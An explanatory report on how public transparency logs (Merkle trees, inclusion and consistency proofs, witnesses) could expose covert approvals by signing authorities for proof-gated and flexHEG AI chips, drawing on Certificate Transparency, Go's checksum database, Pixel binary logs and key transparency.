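# Transparency logs as a check on signing authorities, and their use for proof-gated AI hardware

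## What a signing authority can approve in secret

A signing authority is a body whose digital signature makes a device accept a file, a key or a rule. Most modern electronics depend on one. A phone installs an update because the phone's maker signed it, and refuses the update if even one byte has changed since. This stops strangers from getting a device to accept their own files, but it also lets whoever controls the signing keys secretly approve something and send it to a few devices, which outsiders can hardly observe.

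A transparency log is one answer to that problem. It is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or change one without detection. Web browsers already use such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates. A log might do the same for approvals given to AI chips, particularly *proof-gated hardware*, a proposed kind of chip that acts only after it receives a proof that the action meets an approved specification. The specification is the formal statement of what the proof must establish. There is no public sign that anyone has built such a chip, or a log of approvals for one, so conclusions about either are inferences from proposals and related systems.

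### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits. If one letter of the file changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has a file's hash can therefore check later whether they hold the right file.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that hash, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key.

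The authority signs with a private key, and devices carry only the matching public key, which the manufacturer often fixes in the silicon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes how Nvidia's H100 accelerator starts up only with firmware (its low-level code) that passes a signature check. The chip has no information about who holds the private key today or why they used it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on hardware licences for AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority, so the system's basic trust assumptions should include custody of that key.

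### Hardware that demands a proof

The proposal for proof-gated AI hardware goes back to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). It builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The device runs a checker, a program or circuit that tests whether the proof is valid, so there is no need to trust whoever wrote the program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof verifier for a system called Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python.

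They add *provable contracts* on top of this, which are secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before allowing a physical action. A graphics processor under such a contract could not run code without an acceptable proof, and the same could apply to a drone or a DNA synthesiser. *Provable meta-contracts* govern how people create and amend the contracts. A meta-contract might set the voting procedure for an update, or require every contract to comply with local law.

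In this scheme, AI systems may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People don't have to follow the proofs, only to understand the specification and a few hundred lines of checker code. This reduces what humans must trust to something they can read, but it also concentrates all the remaining risk there. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If an authority approves a specification that every program satisfies (formally, just the statement "true"), every program has a trivial valid proof, and the chip runs whatever it receives even though the checker works perfectly. A checker with a logical error would do similar damage even if the specification were sound, because anyone who knew of the error could "prove" a falsehood. A newly approved key would let its holder sign more bad specifications or faulty checkers.

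An *approval* here is a signed statement that devices may rely on a given specification, checker version or key. A device cannot catch a bad approval by checking proofs, because the approval determines what the device accepts as a proof.

Discussing nuclear launch procedures, Tegmark and Omohundro warn that small groups with too much power become targets for persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and they propose contracts in secure hardware as a solution. But somebody still has to amend the contracts. If a meta-contract puts amendments to a vote, the voters become the small group worth bribing. A meta-contract that limited the content of future updates would protect better against this, but the engineers who studied that idea most closely concluded that it would have to wait.

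### How a flexHEG device accepts an update

Those engineers were working on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, the closest thing to an engineering plan for proof-gated hardware. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned three reports on them, which appeared in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, auditable chip called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can monitor and block what goes in and out. Its firmware may hold a set of rules, such as a cap on the computation used to train one model. These rules need not involve mathematical proofs, so flexHEGs are related to proof-gated hardware but not the same, though both raise the same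 problem of who may change the rules.

David "davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the concept, wanted rulesets to restrict later rulesets, so that no future update could, for example, force chips to report to a government. Petrie and colleagues judged this most likely infeasible in early versions. It would require a formal language for rules, exact definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even then, they add, the people with the power to set rules might decline to limit their own power. Without limits on what a ruleset can contain, protection depends on who has to sign it.

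Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give pseudocode for that check. The device stores a table of *n* authorised signers with their public keys, and a threshold *k*. When an update arrives with some signatures attached, the device does the following:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware.
2. Take the signatures one at a time, skipping any from a signer who is not in the table or who already counts towards the total.
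3. Test each remaining signature against the hash, using that signer's public key, and add the signer to the count if it is valid.
4. Accept the update once the count reaches *k*, or reject it if the signatures run out first.

The threshold can vary with the stakes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. An update can also replace the table of signers or the threshold, so *k* of the current signers may be able to decide who can approve later updates. Most importantly for secrecy, the check uses only the firmware, the signatures, the table and the threshold, so it can't establish who else received the file or whether anyone outside the signing group knows that it exists.

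For agreements between major states, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a stricter rule under which every approver must sign every rule change. Each then has a veto. The price is slowness, and a system whose tolerance for risk is that of its most relaxed member. Their worry about *k*-of-*n* voting is that the others may gang up on a state that cannot block an update alone, for example by throttling a type of chip that mainly that state uses. Blocking takes more than *n* − *k* votes. (Aarne and Petrie put the bar at *n* − *k*, which is one vote short: with five votes and a threshold of three, a state holding two still loses to the other three.)

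Updates in this scheme also expire. A clock on the device tracks each update's lifetime, which is three months in Aarne and Petrie's example. When the time is up, the device locks or falls back to a restrictive baseline. Without expiry, owners could avoid new rules by never updating. But because updates also need unanimous approval, a single approver could shut down every chip in the world by refusing to sign the next one. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version.

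Operating licences are another way to enforce updates. A device can require a time-limited licence from an authority, either to run at all or only for particular actions such as very large training runs. The authority revokes a licence by not renewing it, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block an explicit stop order. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each licence name a minimum firmware version, so that operators must adopt the current rules by the time their old licence runs out. Licences and updates can travel by any channel, even by hand into a data centre with no internet connection. This helps security but makes covert approvals harder to spot by watching network traffic.

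### What exists in late 2026

H100 chips can already check firmware signatures and produce signed reports about their own state, but most of the other parts of proof-gated hardware do not exist yet. Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates flexHEG-based verification as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also finds no prototype of schemes in which several parties must jointly sign before a training run can start, and gives them the lowest rating, "speculative". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise reports that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad splits the engineering into six smaller problems and acknowledges that some remain unsolved.

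Companies have deployed chip tracking at scale. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips and now covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. The Chip Security Act, which also concerns location, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the US Senate's annual defence bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Neither the tool nor the Act involves checking proofs. In the revised thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA judges that timely international consensus on a "gatekeeper" workflow, in which powerful AI runs only behind verified checks, has become less likely.

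Secret approvals could become a problem before the 2030s. Petrie and Aarne note that modified firmware might be enough to make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation from a manufacturer or regulator. If so, a software update could give one of them licensing authority well before any chip that checks proofs is available.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that someone with the key approved that particular file. A device that receives a good update cannot detect whether the same approvers also signed a different one for someone else.

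Showing the signature proves that a stakeholder signed an update, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving a stakeholder did not sign one would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. A single machine can produce a signature offline in a fraction of a second without leaving a trace anywhere else, and copying a private key does not alter the original. An auditor would therefore have to account for every machine that could have produced the signature, including backups, and would need some reason to believe that no copy of the key ever left them. Petrie and colleagues likewise rate proving that a state has issued no licence for a certain chip as much harder than proving that a licence exists. A state might want to prove this so that its rivals can take the chip to be idle without inspecting it.

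Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which all the approvers respond to new evidence of risk by signing a more restrictive firmware version. One approver, or a small group, then secretly signs a lifetime extension for the old version and keeps using it in some data centres. Every signature is valid and every check passes, and the devices running on the extension cannot detect that the new version exists. Requiring unanimity for new firmware does not prevent this, because the group needs only an extension, which takes fewer signatures. In general, a group seeking a secret approval has to satisfy only the weakest signing rule that serves its purpose.

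The proposed remedies all have weaknesses. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder, but it lets a smaller group block extensions for everyone by withholding its signatures. Making chips report their firmware version works only for chips that the owner presents for checking, and an owner can always claim that some went missing in transit.

Aarne and Petrie's most interesting suggestion is to keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would give everything it signs a serial number and refuse to sign conflicting approvals. A secret approval might then also leave a visible gap, such as a missing number 42 between 41 and 43. They leave the details to further research. The obvious weakness is that the numbering works only for keys that have never existed outside such a device. Somebody would also have to collect and compare the numbers.

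A transparency log can make hidden approvals useless without having to prove that none exist, provided that devices refuse any approval that arrives without evidence of logging. Davidad's requirements for a flexHEG already point this way, since he wants policies to be public "to a certain extent" and wants the governing body to have no secret way to shut down an owner's computing. The *k*-of-*n* check, as written in the reports, does not enforce this, because a device will accept the approvers' signatures whether or not they keep their promise to publish.

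### Four ways to obtain a secret approval

The threats are easier to see in an example, whose figures here are invented. A fleet of 100,000 proof-gated accelerators has five approvers, three of whom must sign each approval. They issue about 50 approvals a year, each valid for 90 days, so about twelve are in force on an average day. The fleet also relies on a transparency log with seven witnesses, independent parties who each sign the log's latest summary only after checking that it extends the last one they saw. A device accepts the summary only if at least five witnesses have signed it.

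Suppose someone obtains one covert approval before any log is in place and sends it to 2,000 of the accelerators, or 2% of the fleet. Over 90 days, those chips would provide 4.3 million accelerator-hours under rules that nobody else has seen. They could not distinguish the covert approval from the dozen legitimate ones.

A public record helps most when an approval is signed with stolen keys. A thief needs private keys from three of the five approvers. Those three approvers do not know that the approval exists, but if they saw it they would recognise at once that it was not theirs, and they would be free to say so and have every reason to.

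**A rogue insider** who prepares the file for signing can swap the specification beforehand and collect genuine signatures from approvers who believe they are signing something else. This is easier than misusing the approvers' signing machines, which seems to require conspirators in three institutions because access to one approver's machine yields only one signature. A log entry for the swapped specification would match the approvers' own records, so publishing it helps only if somebody reads the specification.

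**Signers can be compelled.** A court order with a secrecy clause, a threat or blackmail can force someone to sign even though they know exactly what is wrong, and prevent them from speaking about it. The risk depends on where the approvers live and keep their keys. If three of the five are within reach of one government, that government can meet the threshold without stealing anything. Whether the certainty of publication would deter it is a separate question.

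**A colluding authority.** Three approvers want the approval and sign it. Their staff follow instructions and their internal records are in order. Nobody involved has a motive to object, so detection depends on the two remaining approvers, rival states and any member of the public who is looking. The secret extension in Aarne and Petrie's scenario is an example. Colluding approvers may also have influence beyond their own keys, and could pressure the log's operator or witnesses.

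In all four cases, a covert approval is more likely to leak if it tightens the rules than if it loosens them. Tightening the rules, for instance by throttling a competitor's chips, harms someone who holds a copy of the signed file and can publish it. An approval that loosens the rules goes to a data centre that wanted it, so the people with copies are likely to benefit from keeping it secret. Outsiders therefore need a log most for approvals that loosen the rules.

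### Covert approvals and openly harmful ones

An approval is covert if outsiders cannot find out that it exists, and harmful if devices relying on it do damage. An approval can be one without the other. For example, the five approvers might openly publish a ruleset that cripples one country's chips. A log would preserve the evidence of who signed it and when, but would not stop it. Aarne and Petrie's veto for every major state is aimed at that kind of abuse. It lets a state block the vote but does not address secrecy.

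An approval can also be public while its harm stays hidden. The approvers might properly log a specification of several thousand lines that omits one condition, and no one would notice the harm until someone competent read it closely. Harmless approvals can be secret as well. An authority may sign an urgent repair in private so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before the chips have the fix. A rule that every approval must be public would expose that repair.

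## How an append-only log proves what it contains

A device in a data centre with no internet connection cannot look up an approval in a public record. To refuse unlogged approvals, it needs evidence of logging that arrives with the approval and that it can check alone. That evidence must be reliable even if the log's operator is colluding with the people who signed the approval.

The operator could publish the SHA-256 hash of the full list of approvals, and any later change to the list would change the hash. But a device checking one approval would then need the entire list. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, gives the same protection and lets anyone check one entry with a handful of hashes. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the first protocol for logging website certificates, uses Merkle trees for its logs.

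### Eight approvals in a tree

Log entries are numbered from zero, so the first eight approvals for the example fleet are entries 0 to 7. The operator hashes each approval to get its *leaf hash*, then hashes the leaf hashes together in pairs to get four parent hashes. Hashing those in pairs gives two more, and hashing these two together gives the *root*, the single hash at the top.

This example uses a toy rule in place of SHA-256 so the hashes can be computed by hand. Every hash is a two-digit number, and the leaf hashes are arbitrary. A parent's hash is the last two digits of 3 × left child + 7 × right child. The first two leaves, 14 and 58, give 42 + 406 = 448, so their parent is 48.

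```
root                        37
                      /            \
                 90                    81
               /    \                /    \
parents      48      78            28      71
            /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
leaves     14  58  87  31        65  19  73  36
approval    0   1   2   3         4   5   6   7
```

Each hash depends on everything below it. If someone altered approval 5 and its leaf hash changed from 19 to 20, the three hashes above it would change from 28 to 35, from 81 to 02, and from 37 to 84. The root therefore fixes the content of all eight approvals. It also fixes their order, because swapping a left and a right child generally gives a different parent.

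The real construction puts a 0x00 byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 0x01 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, a cheat could join two leaf hashes and pass the result off as an entry, since it would have the same hash as their parent. To handle logs whose size is not a power of two, the operator splits the list at the largest power of two below its length, then splits each part the same way. For example, 500 approvals are first split into a left part of 256 and a right part of 244. The number of entries alone therefore determines the shape of the tree.

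The operator then signs a short statement of the tree's size and root, called a *checkpoint*. In the web protocol, it is called a signed tree head and also includes the time. In the newer plain-text format shown in Valsorda's slides, *Modern Transparency Logs*, a checkpoint is a few lines giving the log's name, the number of entries, the root hash, and the signatures of the log and any witnesses. The checkpoint for the tree above would have size 8 and root 37.

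### Checking that an entry is there

Suppose a device receives approval 5 together with that checkpoint. The inclusion proof for approval 5 is a list of three hashes, 65, 71 and 90. These are the neighbours of the hashes on the path from approval 5 up to the root, and the device needs nothing else from the rest of the tree.

1. Check the log's signature on the checkpoint, using the log's public key, which the device already carries.
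2. Hash the approval itself. The result is 19.
3. Combine 65 and 19. This gives 195 + 133 = 328, so the parent is 28.
4. Combine 28 and 71. This gives 84 + 497 = 581, so the next hash is 81.
5. Combine 90 and 81. This gives 270 + 567 = 837, so the top hash is 37.
6. Compare the result with the root in the checkpoint. They match, so the tree contains approval 5.

The device uses the entry's number in binary, such as 101 for entry 5, to work out which hash goes on the left. Reading from the right, a 1 means the hash computed so far is the right child, and a 0 means it is the left child. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the complete procedure, including the extra steps for lopsided trees. It is short enough to fit comfortably in firmware and needs no secrets or network connection.

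### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log at one checkpoint. On its own, it would not stop an operator from logging a covert approval, waiting for devices to accept it, and then publishing a new tree without it. Anyone who kept the earlier checkpoint can use consistency proofs to detect the removal.

Suppose an auditor saved the checkpoint when the log had four entries and the root was 90. That hash is now the top of the left half of the eight-entry tree. To show that the new tree extends the old one, the operator supplies a single hash, 81, which covers the four new approvals. The auditor combines the saved 90 with 81 and gets 837, which gives 37, the new root. The old root went into the calculation unchanged, so the first four approvals must be the same as before.

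The proof is longer when the old tree's root does not appear in the new tree. At six entries the root was 66 (from 90 and 28), which is not in the eight-entry tree, so the operator has to supply three hashes: 28, 71 and 90. The auditor first combines 90 and 28 to get 66, which confirms that those two hashes make up the old tree. The auditor then combines 28 with 71 to get 81, and 90 with 81 to get the new root, 37, which confirms that the new tree contains the same two hashes.

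Witnesses run this check before they cosign a checkpoint. A monitor, which reads every entry anyway, can instead rebuild the whole tree and compare roots. Rebuilding the tree for 500 approvals takes 999 hash computations, which is trivial for a laptop.

### What a forger would have to break

The toy rule is easy to cheat. A forger who wants a different approval, with leaf hash 20, to pass as entry 5 can replace the 65 in the inclusion proof with 96. Since 3 × 96 + 7 × 20 = 428, the next hash is still 28 and the hashes above it don't change. Nobody knows how to work backwards through SHA-256 in this way, so the forger would have to try inputs until one gave the right 256 bits, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

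Colluding approvers have a somewhat easier task because they can prepare both documents in advance. They need a harmless approval and a harmful one with the same hash, so that they can log the first and send the second to the chips. Any matching pair will do, which reduces the work to about 2¹²⁸ attempts. That would take about ten billion years at 10²¹ hashes a second.

The log's signing key is much easier to compromise than the hash function. Anyone who steals the key can sign false checkpoints, and so can the operator, who already has it. But the key does not help anyone remove an entry from a history that others have saved. The operator can sign a tree that omits approval 5, but cannot produce a valid consistency proof between that tree and an earlier checkpoint that covered the approval.

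### How large the proofs are

An inclusion proof for a log with *n* entries needs at most log₂(*n*) hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds at most one hash. Each hash takes 32 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash. The example fleet would accumulate 500 approvals in ten years, and 2⁹ is 512, so nine hashes are enough for any inclusion proof.

| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof, at most | Consistency proof, at most |
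|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes (96 bytes) | 4 hashes (128 bytes) |
| 500 | 9 hashes (288 bytes) | 10 hashes (320 bytes) |
| 1 billion | 30 hashes (960 bytes) | 31 hashes (992 bytes) |

At this scale the signatures take up more room than the inclusion proof. Valsorda combines an inclusion proof, a checkpoint and enough cosignatures into a bundle that a device can verify offline. With a common 64-byte signature type, the log's signature and five cosignatures add 384 bytes, so the whole bundle for one of the example approvals should be under a kilobyte.

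### Why a promise to log is weaker than a proof

A website certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to a particular site. When an authority submits a certificate to a web log of the original kind, the log immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed period, the merge delay, instead of a proof that the log contains it. The promise is called a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. The authority usually embeds the SCT in the certificate, where browsers look for it.

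The merge delay was conventionally 24 hours, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), a post from Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that also runs logs. (RFC 6962 is the 2013 protocol.) Updating the tree before replying would have slowed the issuing of certificates, so logs replied with a promise instead. Laurie and colleagues also did not want a connection to a website to stall while the browser contacted a log, perhaps from behind a firewall that blocked it, so they left the checking of promises until later.

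A promise proves only that someone used the log's key to sign it. A dishonest log operator can sign one and never add the entry, which Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes as an omission attack. A monitor can't detect the omission by reading every entry, because the log contains no record of the promise. Someone who holds the promise has to request an inclusion proof and fail to get one. Browsers hold many promises, but none of the browsers Treitz examined checks inclusion itself, partly because the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. Google instead checks a random sample of promises from Chrome users who have opted in.

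The omission attack would probably be harder to catch with AI chips. The only people holding the promise for a covert approval might be the approvers who signed it and the data centre operators who wanted it, and none of them would have a reason to check.

Even when a log is honest, a bad certificate can be in use for some time before anyone can find it in the log. The 2013 protocol put the maximum at one merge delay. The later version raised it to two, because a log may return a checkpoint that is already one merge delay old. With a 24-hour delay, the 2,000 accelerators that received a covert approval in the example could run for 48 hours, or 96,000 accelerator-hours in total, before the approval had to appear in public.

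### Static logs add the entry before they reply

Log operators also struggled to meet their promised merge delays. Aas reports several incidents in which important logs overran theirs, and browsers can stop trusting a log that does so. Under the old design, Let's Encrypt spent nearly a million dollars a year keeping its entries in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each. Readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded the logs, and the limits that operators imposed in response slowed the monitoring that the logs existed to support.

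*The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) describes the replacement, a design developed with Let's Encrypt. A Sunlight log collects submissions, adds them to the tree in one batch every second, and only then replies. This takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. The reply keeps the format of a signed promise to add the entry, so browsers did not need to change, even though the log has already added it. The reply also contains the entry's number, so anyone who has the reply can find the entry and check that it is in the log.

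These logs are called static because they publish the tree as ordinary files. Each file, or *tile*, holds up to 256 hashes. Since 256 is 2⁸, a reader with a full tile of leaf hashes can recompute the next eight levels of the tree, so the log has to publish only every eighth level. Readers download the tiles they need and assemble their own proofs, whereas older logs had to compute an answer to each request. A full tile never changes, so ordinary web hosts can store and serve copies cheaply. Ten years of approvals for the example fleet would fill one tile and put 244 hashes in a second and a single hash in a third, about 16 kilobytes in total. Valsorda estimated that even at web scale, accepting and storing entries in the cloud should cost less than $5,000 a year, excluding the cost of serving them to readers.

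A log can still add an entry before publishing it. A static log could reserve a number for an entry, reply, and release the tile and checkpoint later, as DeBlasio (2025) acknowledged in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* when an engineer asked why the permitted delay was not zero. Copies also take time to spread across the internet. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows static logs a merge delay of up to one minute.

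An overload in August 2026 gave some idea of how the new design fails. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that submissions to one log jumped from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400, and that the log rejected most of them for half an hour. It lost no accepted certificates and added each one within its 60-second limit, though some checkpoints came more than a minute apart. Refusing a certificate is much better than breaking a promise to add it, because a submitter who is refused can try another log straight away, whereas a broken promise may go unnoticed until after people have relied on it.

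Web engineers are moving towards putting the proof in the certificate. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, specify a certificate that contains an inclusion proof, so the authority must log the certificate before a site can present it to a browser. In September 2026, Cloudflare announced an authority that will issue such certificates at scale (*Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates*).

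A log of approvals for AI chips could probably skip promises. The example fleet gets about one new approval a week, so waiting a second, or even an hour, for the log to reply would hardly matter. The fleet's devices could require an inclusion proof from the start.

### What the mathematics guarantees

A valid consistency proof between two checkpoints from a log shows that the later tree begins with exactly the entries of the earlier one, in the same order. This holds even if the operator is dishonest, provided that SHA-256 remains secure.

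But the guarantee covers only checkpoints that the same person has seen. An operator could extend the eight-entry tree in two ways, with a ninth entry containing a covert approval in the version shown to the chips and a harmless ninth entry in the version shown to the public. Both trees would pass a consistency check against the root 37, and no one would detect the fraud without comparing the two new checkpoints. The main job of witnesses is to prevent such split views.

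The proofs also cover only hashes, so an operator can put an approval's hash in the tree and withhold the approval itself. Laurie and colleagues tell monitors to treat entries that stay unavailable for a long time as misbehaviour by the log, but a device with a valid inclusion proof cannot tell whether anyone else has been able to download the entry. The tree fixes the order of the entries but doesn't prove when they were added. The operator supplies the date on each checkpoint and could make a new approval look old by backdating checkpoints.

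A short proof can show that an approval is in the log, but no equally short proof can show that one is absent. If a monitor requests every approval that affects a certain type of chip, the log cannot prove that the list it returns is complete. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that whoever checks a log's contents has to download every entry at least once. Downloading everything is a burden on the web, where authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, but not for a log with 500 approvals.

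Finally, a valid proof doesn't show whether an entry is true or safe, so somebody still has to read it. The site transparency.dev compares an unread log to a shop's security cameras that nobody is watching. The footage may help explain how a theft happened, but only after the thief has left with the goods.

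## Public logs in use for certificates, software, keys and signatures

What a log records determines who can spot a bad entry. *The Architecture of Accountability*, Blauzvern's talk on software transparency, describes logs using the claimant model. One party makes a claim, and another relies on it to do something they would not do if it were false. A verifier can check the claim, and an arbiter acts if it is false. Blauzvern gives the example of a list of lunches that someone keeps for their nutritionist. Even if the list is append-only, it has little value as a log because nobody else knows what the person ate.

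The table compares the main public logs by who makes the claims, what they claim, who can detect a false claim, and who rejects claims that are not in the log.

| Log | Who makes the claim | What they claim | Who can tell that it is false | Who refuses unlogged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A certificate authority | This key belongs to this website | The website's owner | Browsers |
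| Go checksum database | Google | This version of this module has this hash | The module's author, or anyone if one version has two hashes | The `go` command |
| Google's Pixel and app logs | Google | Google meant to release this software | Google | Nobody automatically, though owners can check by hand |
| Key transparency | A messaging service | This key belongs to this user | The user, through their own app | Usually nobody, though the app may show a warning |
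| Sigstore | A software publisher | The owner of this account signed this file | The account's owner | Tools that check Sigstore signatures |
| Sigsum | The holder of a signing key | The key's owner signed this file | The key's owner | Tools set up to require a Sigsum proof |

In most rows, the person who can recognise a false claim is also someone it would harm. For example, a website's owner knows which certificates they requested, and a developer knows which files they signed. Approvals for AI chips often have no such person, which is the main difficulty in applying any of these designs to them.

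### Certificate Transparency

In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers accepted the certificates, and Google had no way to look up what DigiNotar had signed in its name. Certificate Transparency, which records certificates in public logs, was the response. According to Blauzvern, the first public log opened in 2013, Chrome first required logging in 2015, and all major browsers now require it.

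Certificate authorities submit certificates, log operators record them, and browsers enforce the logging requirement. Site owners, or monitoring services acting for them, check the logs for certificates that the owners never requested. According to agwa.name, a blog whose author runs the monitoring company SSLMate, a browser shows an error page instead of the site if the certificate has signed promises from too few recognised logs. Apple and Chrome each publish a list of recognised logs, and Firefox and Edge use Chrome's, so two companies in effect decide which logs are recognised.

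Certificate logs took in 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of 2026, about 120 million a day, according to Cloudflare figures in TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). That total probably counts many certificates more than once, since authorities submit each one to several logs. A single 2025 log in SSLMate's directory holds about 3.05 billion entries. To keep logs from growing forever, operators limit each one to certificates whose expiry dates fall in a set range, typically six months long, and can shut it down once all of them have expired.

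The move to static logs is still under way. Let's Encrypt, which issues about half of all certificates, began to prefer them on 27 March 2026, according to the mailing-list post *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*. TechnologyChecker reports that static logs were receiving about 17% of all entries by June.

An approval log would have one authority and few entries, so it would not need most of these mechanisms. The one most worth copying is the browsers' rule of rejecting certificates that lack evidence of logging. Certificate authorities log their certificates because of that rule, and a signing authority for AI chips would need the same incentive.

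### Go's checksum database

Programs in the Go language are built from modules, which are packages of code that other people publish. Google runs a service that fetches modules for developers and records the name, version and hash of each one in a public log called the checksum database. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda (2025) considers this a better introduction to modern logs than Certificate Transparency. The `go` command checks an inclusion proof for every module it downloads, whereas browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate. Module authors do not have to sign anything or manage keys.

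The log mainly ensures that everyone who installs a given version gets the same code. To give one company a doctored module, Google would have to log that module's hash, and anyone can scan the database for a version with two hashes.

That scan does not catch an attacker who takes over an author's GitHub account and publishes a malicious new version, because that version enters the log normally, with a single hash. Only the author knows that it should not exist. SSLMate's free service Source Spotter lets authors subscribe to a feed of every logged version of their modules, but nearly all of those versions are genuine, so authors are likely to overlook a malicious one.

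agwa.name's *sourcespotter-authorize* (2026) describes a neat solution, published in October. Whenever authors release a version, they run a small tool that computes its hash from their own copy of the code, signs the hash with a private key, and sends it to Source Spotter. Source Spotter then drops that version from the author's feed, so anything left in the feed is unauthorised. A thief would need this second key as well to hide a malicious release. The log only detects the attack, but Go's rules for choosing versions slow the spread of new releases, so an author can often respond before most users have installed the bad one.

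Approvers of AI chips could similarly each keep a list of the approvals they remember making, signed with a key stored well away from their approval key. A thief with three approval keys could still produce a valid approval, but it would not be on any of the three approvers' lists. With only 50 approvals a year, having an independent record to compare against is more important than filtering out noise.

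Software authors could sign their releases instead of using the log, but according to agwa.name, every user would then need the author's public key, and most software communities distribute keys badly. Key distribution is less of a problem for chips, which already carry the approvers' keys. However, signatures alone would not expose secret use of those keys.

### Google's logs of its own software

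Google began logging operating-system images for its Pixel phones in October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). Each entry consists of the build's name and a hash that represents the system images. Google has since added its own Android apps released after 1 May 2026, along with parts of the operating system that it updates separately.

A valid signature does not show that a release was intended, since an employee might have signed a test build by accident. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* therefore describes the log entry as a "certificate of intent". If a Google-signed app from after the start date is missing from the log, Google did not intend to release it. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek, who was involved in the announcement, also addresses secret court orders to send one person a backdoored update. It argues that full binary transparency, a public log of all the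 software on a device, makes such covert distribution infeasible.

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a check that owners must run themselves, by connecting the phone to a computer, installing several developer tools and running a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Very few people will ever do this. The basic procedure also reads the hash from the phone's own operating system, and a malicious version could presumably report the hash of a genuine one. (Google has a fuller procedure for owners who want more confidence.) A covert update aimed at one person could therefore go unnoticed unless that person, or a researcher with access to the phone, checked for it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is stricter, because devices refuse to send data to servers whose software is not in a public log.

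Google could also log a covert build and hope nobody asked about it. The first version of its app log held 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it in 2026, according to Google's technical notes. An outsider who found a strange hash among them would have trouble learning what it was for.

Many more people could verify the entries in the firmware log for the USB Armory, a tiny computer on a USB stick. Each entry names the exact source code, the tools used to build it and the hash of the finished firmware. As transparency.dev explains, anyone can repeat the build and check whether the hash matches. Reproducible builds would suit the checker in proof-gated hardware particularly well. If the checker is only a few hundred lines long, many people could read the source and confirm that the approved program was built from it. Rebuilding would reveal if a harmful program had been approved alongside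 harmless source code, though it would not show whether the checker's logic was sound.

### Key transparency

To send an encrypted message, an app needs the recipient's public key, which it gets from the messaging company's server. A server that supplies a false key can let an attacker read the messages. Key transparency is a public map from users to keys, backed by a log, that lets people check whether everyone else gets the same key for a given user.

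The academic design CONIKS introduced the idea in 2015. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage launched their versions in 2023, followed by Facebook Messenger in November 2025 and Signal in August 2026. WhatsApp's system is based on CONIKS and two successors, SEEMless and Parakeet (Meta, 2023). Meta (2025) reports that Messenger's directory holds billions of entries and publishes an update about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys.

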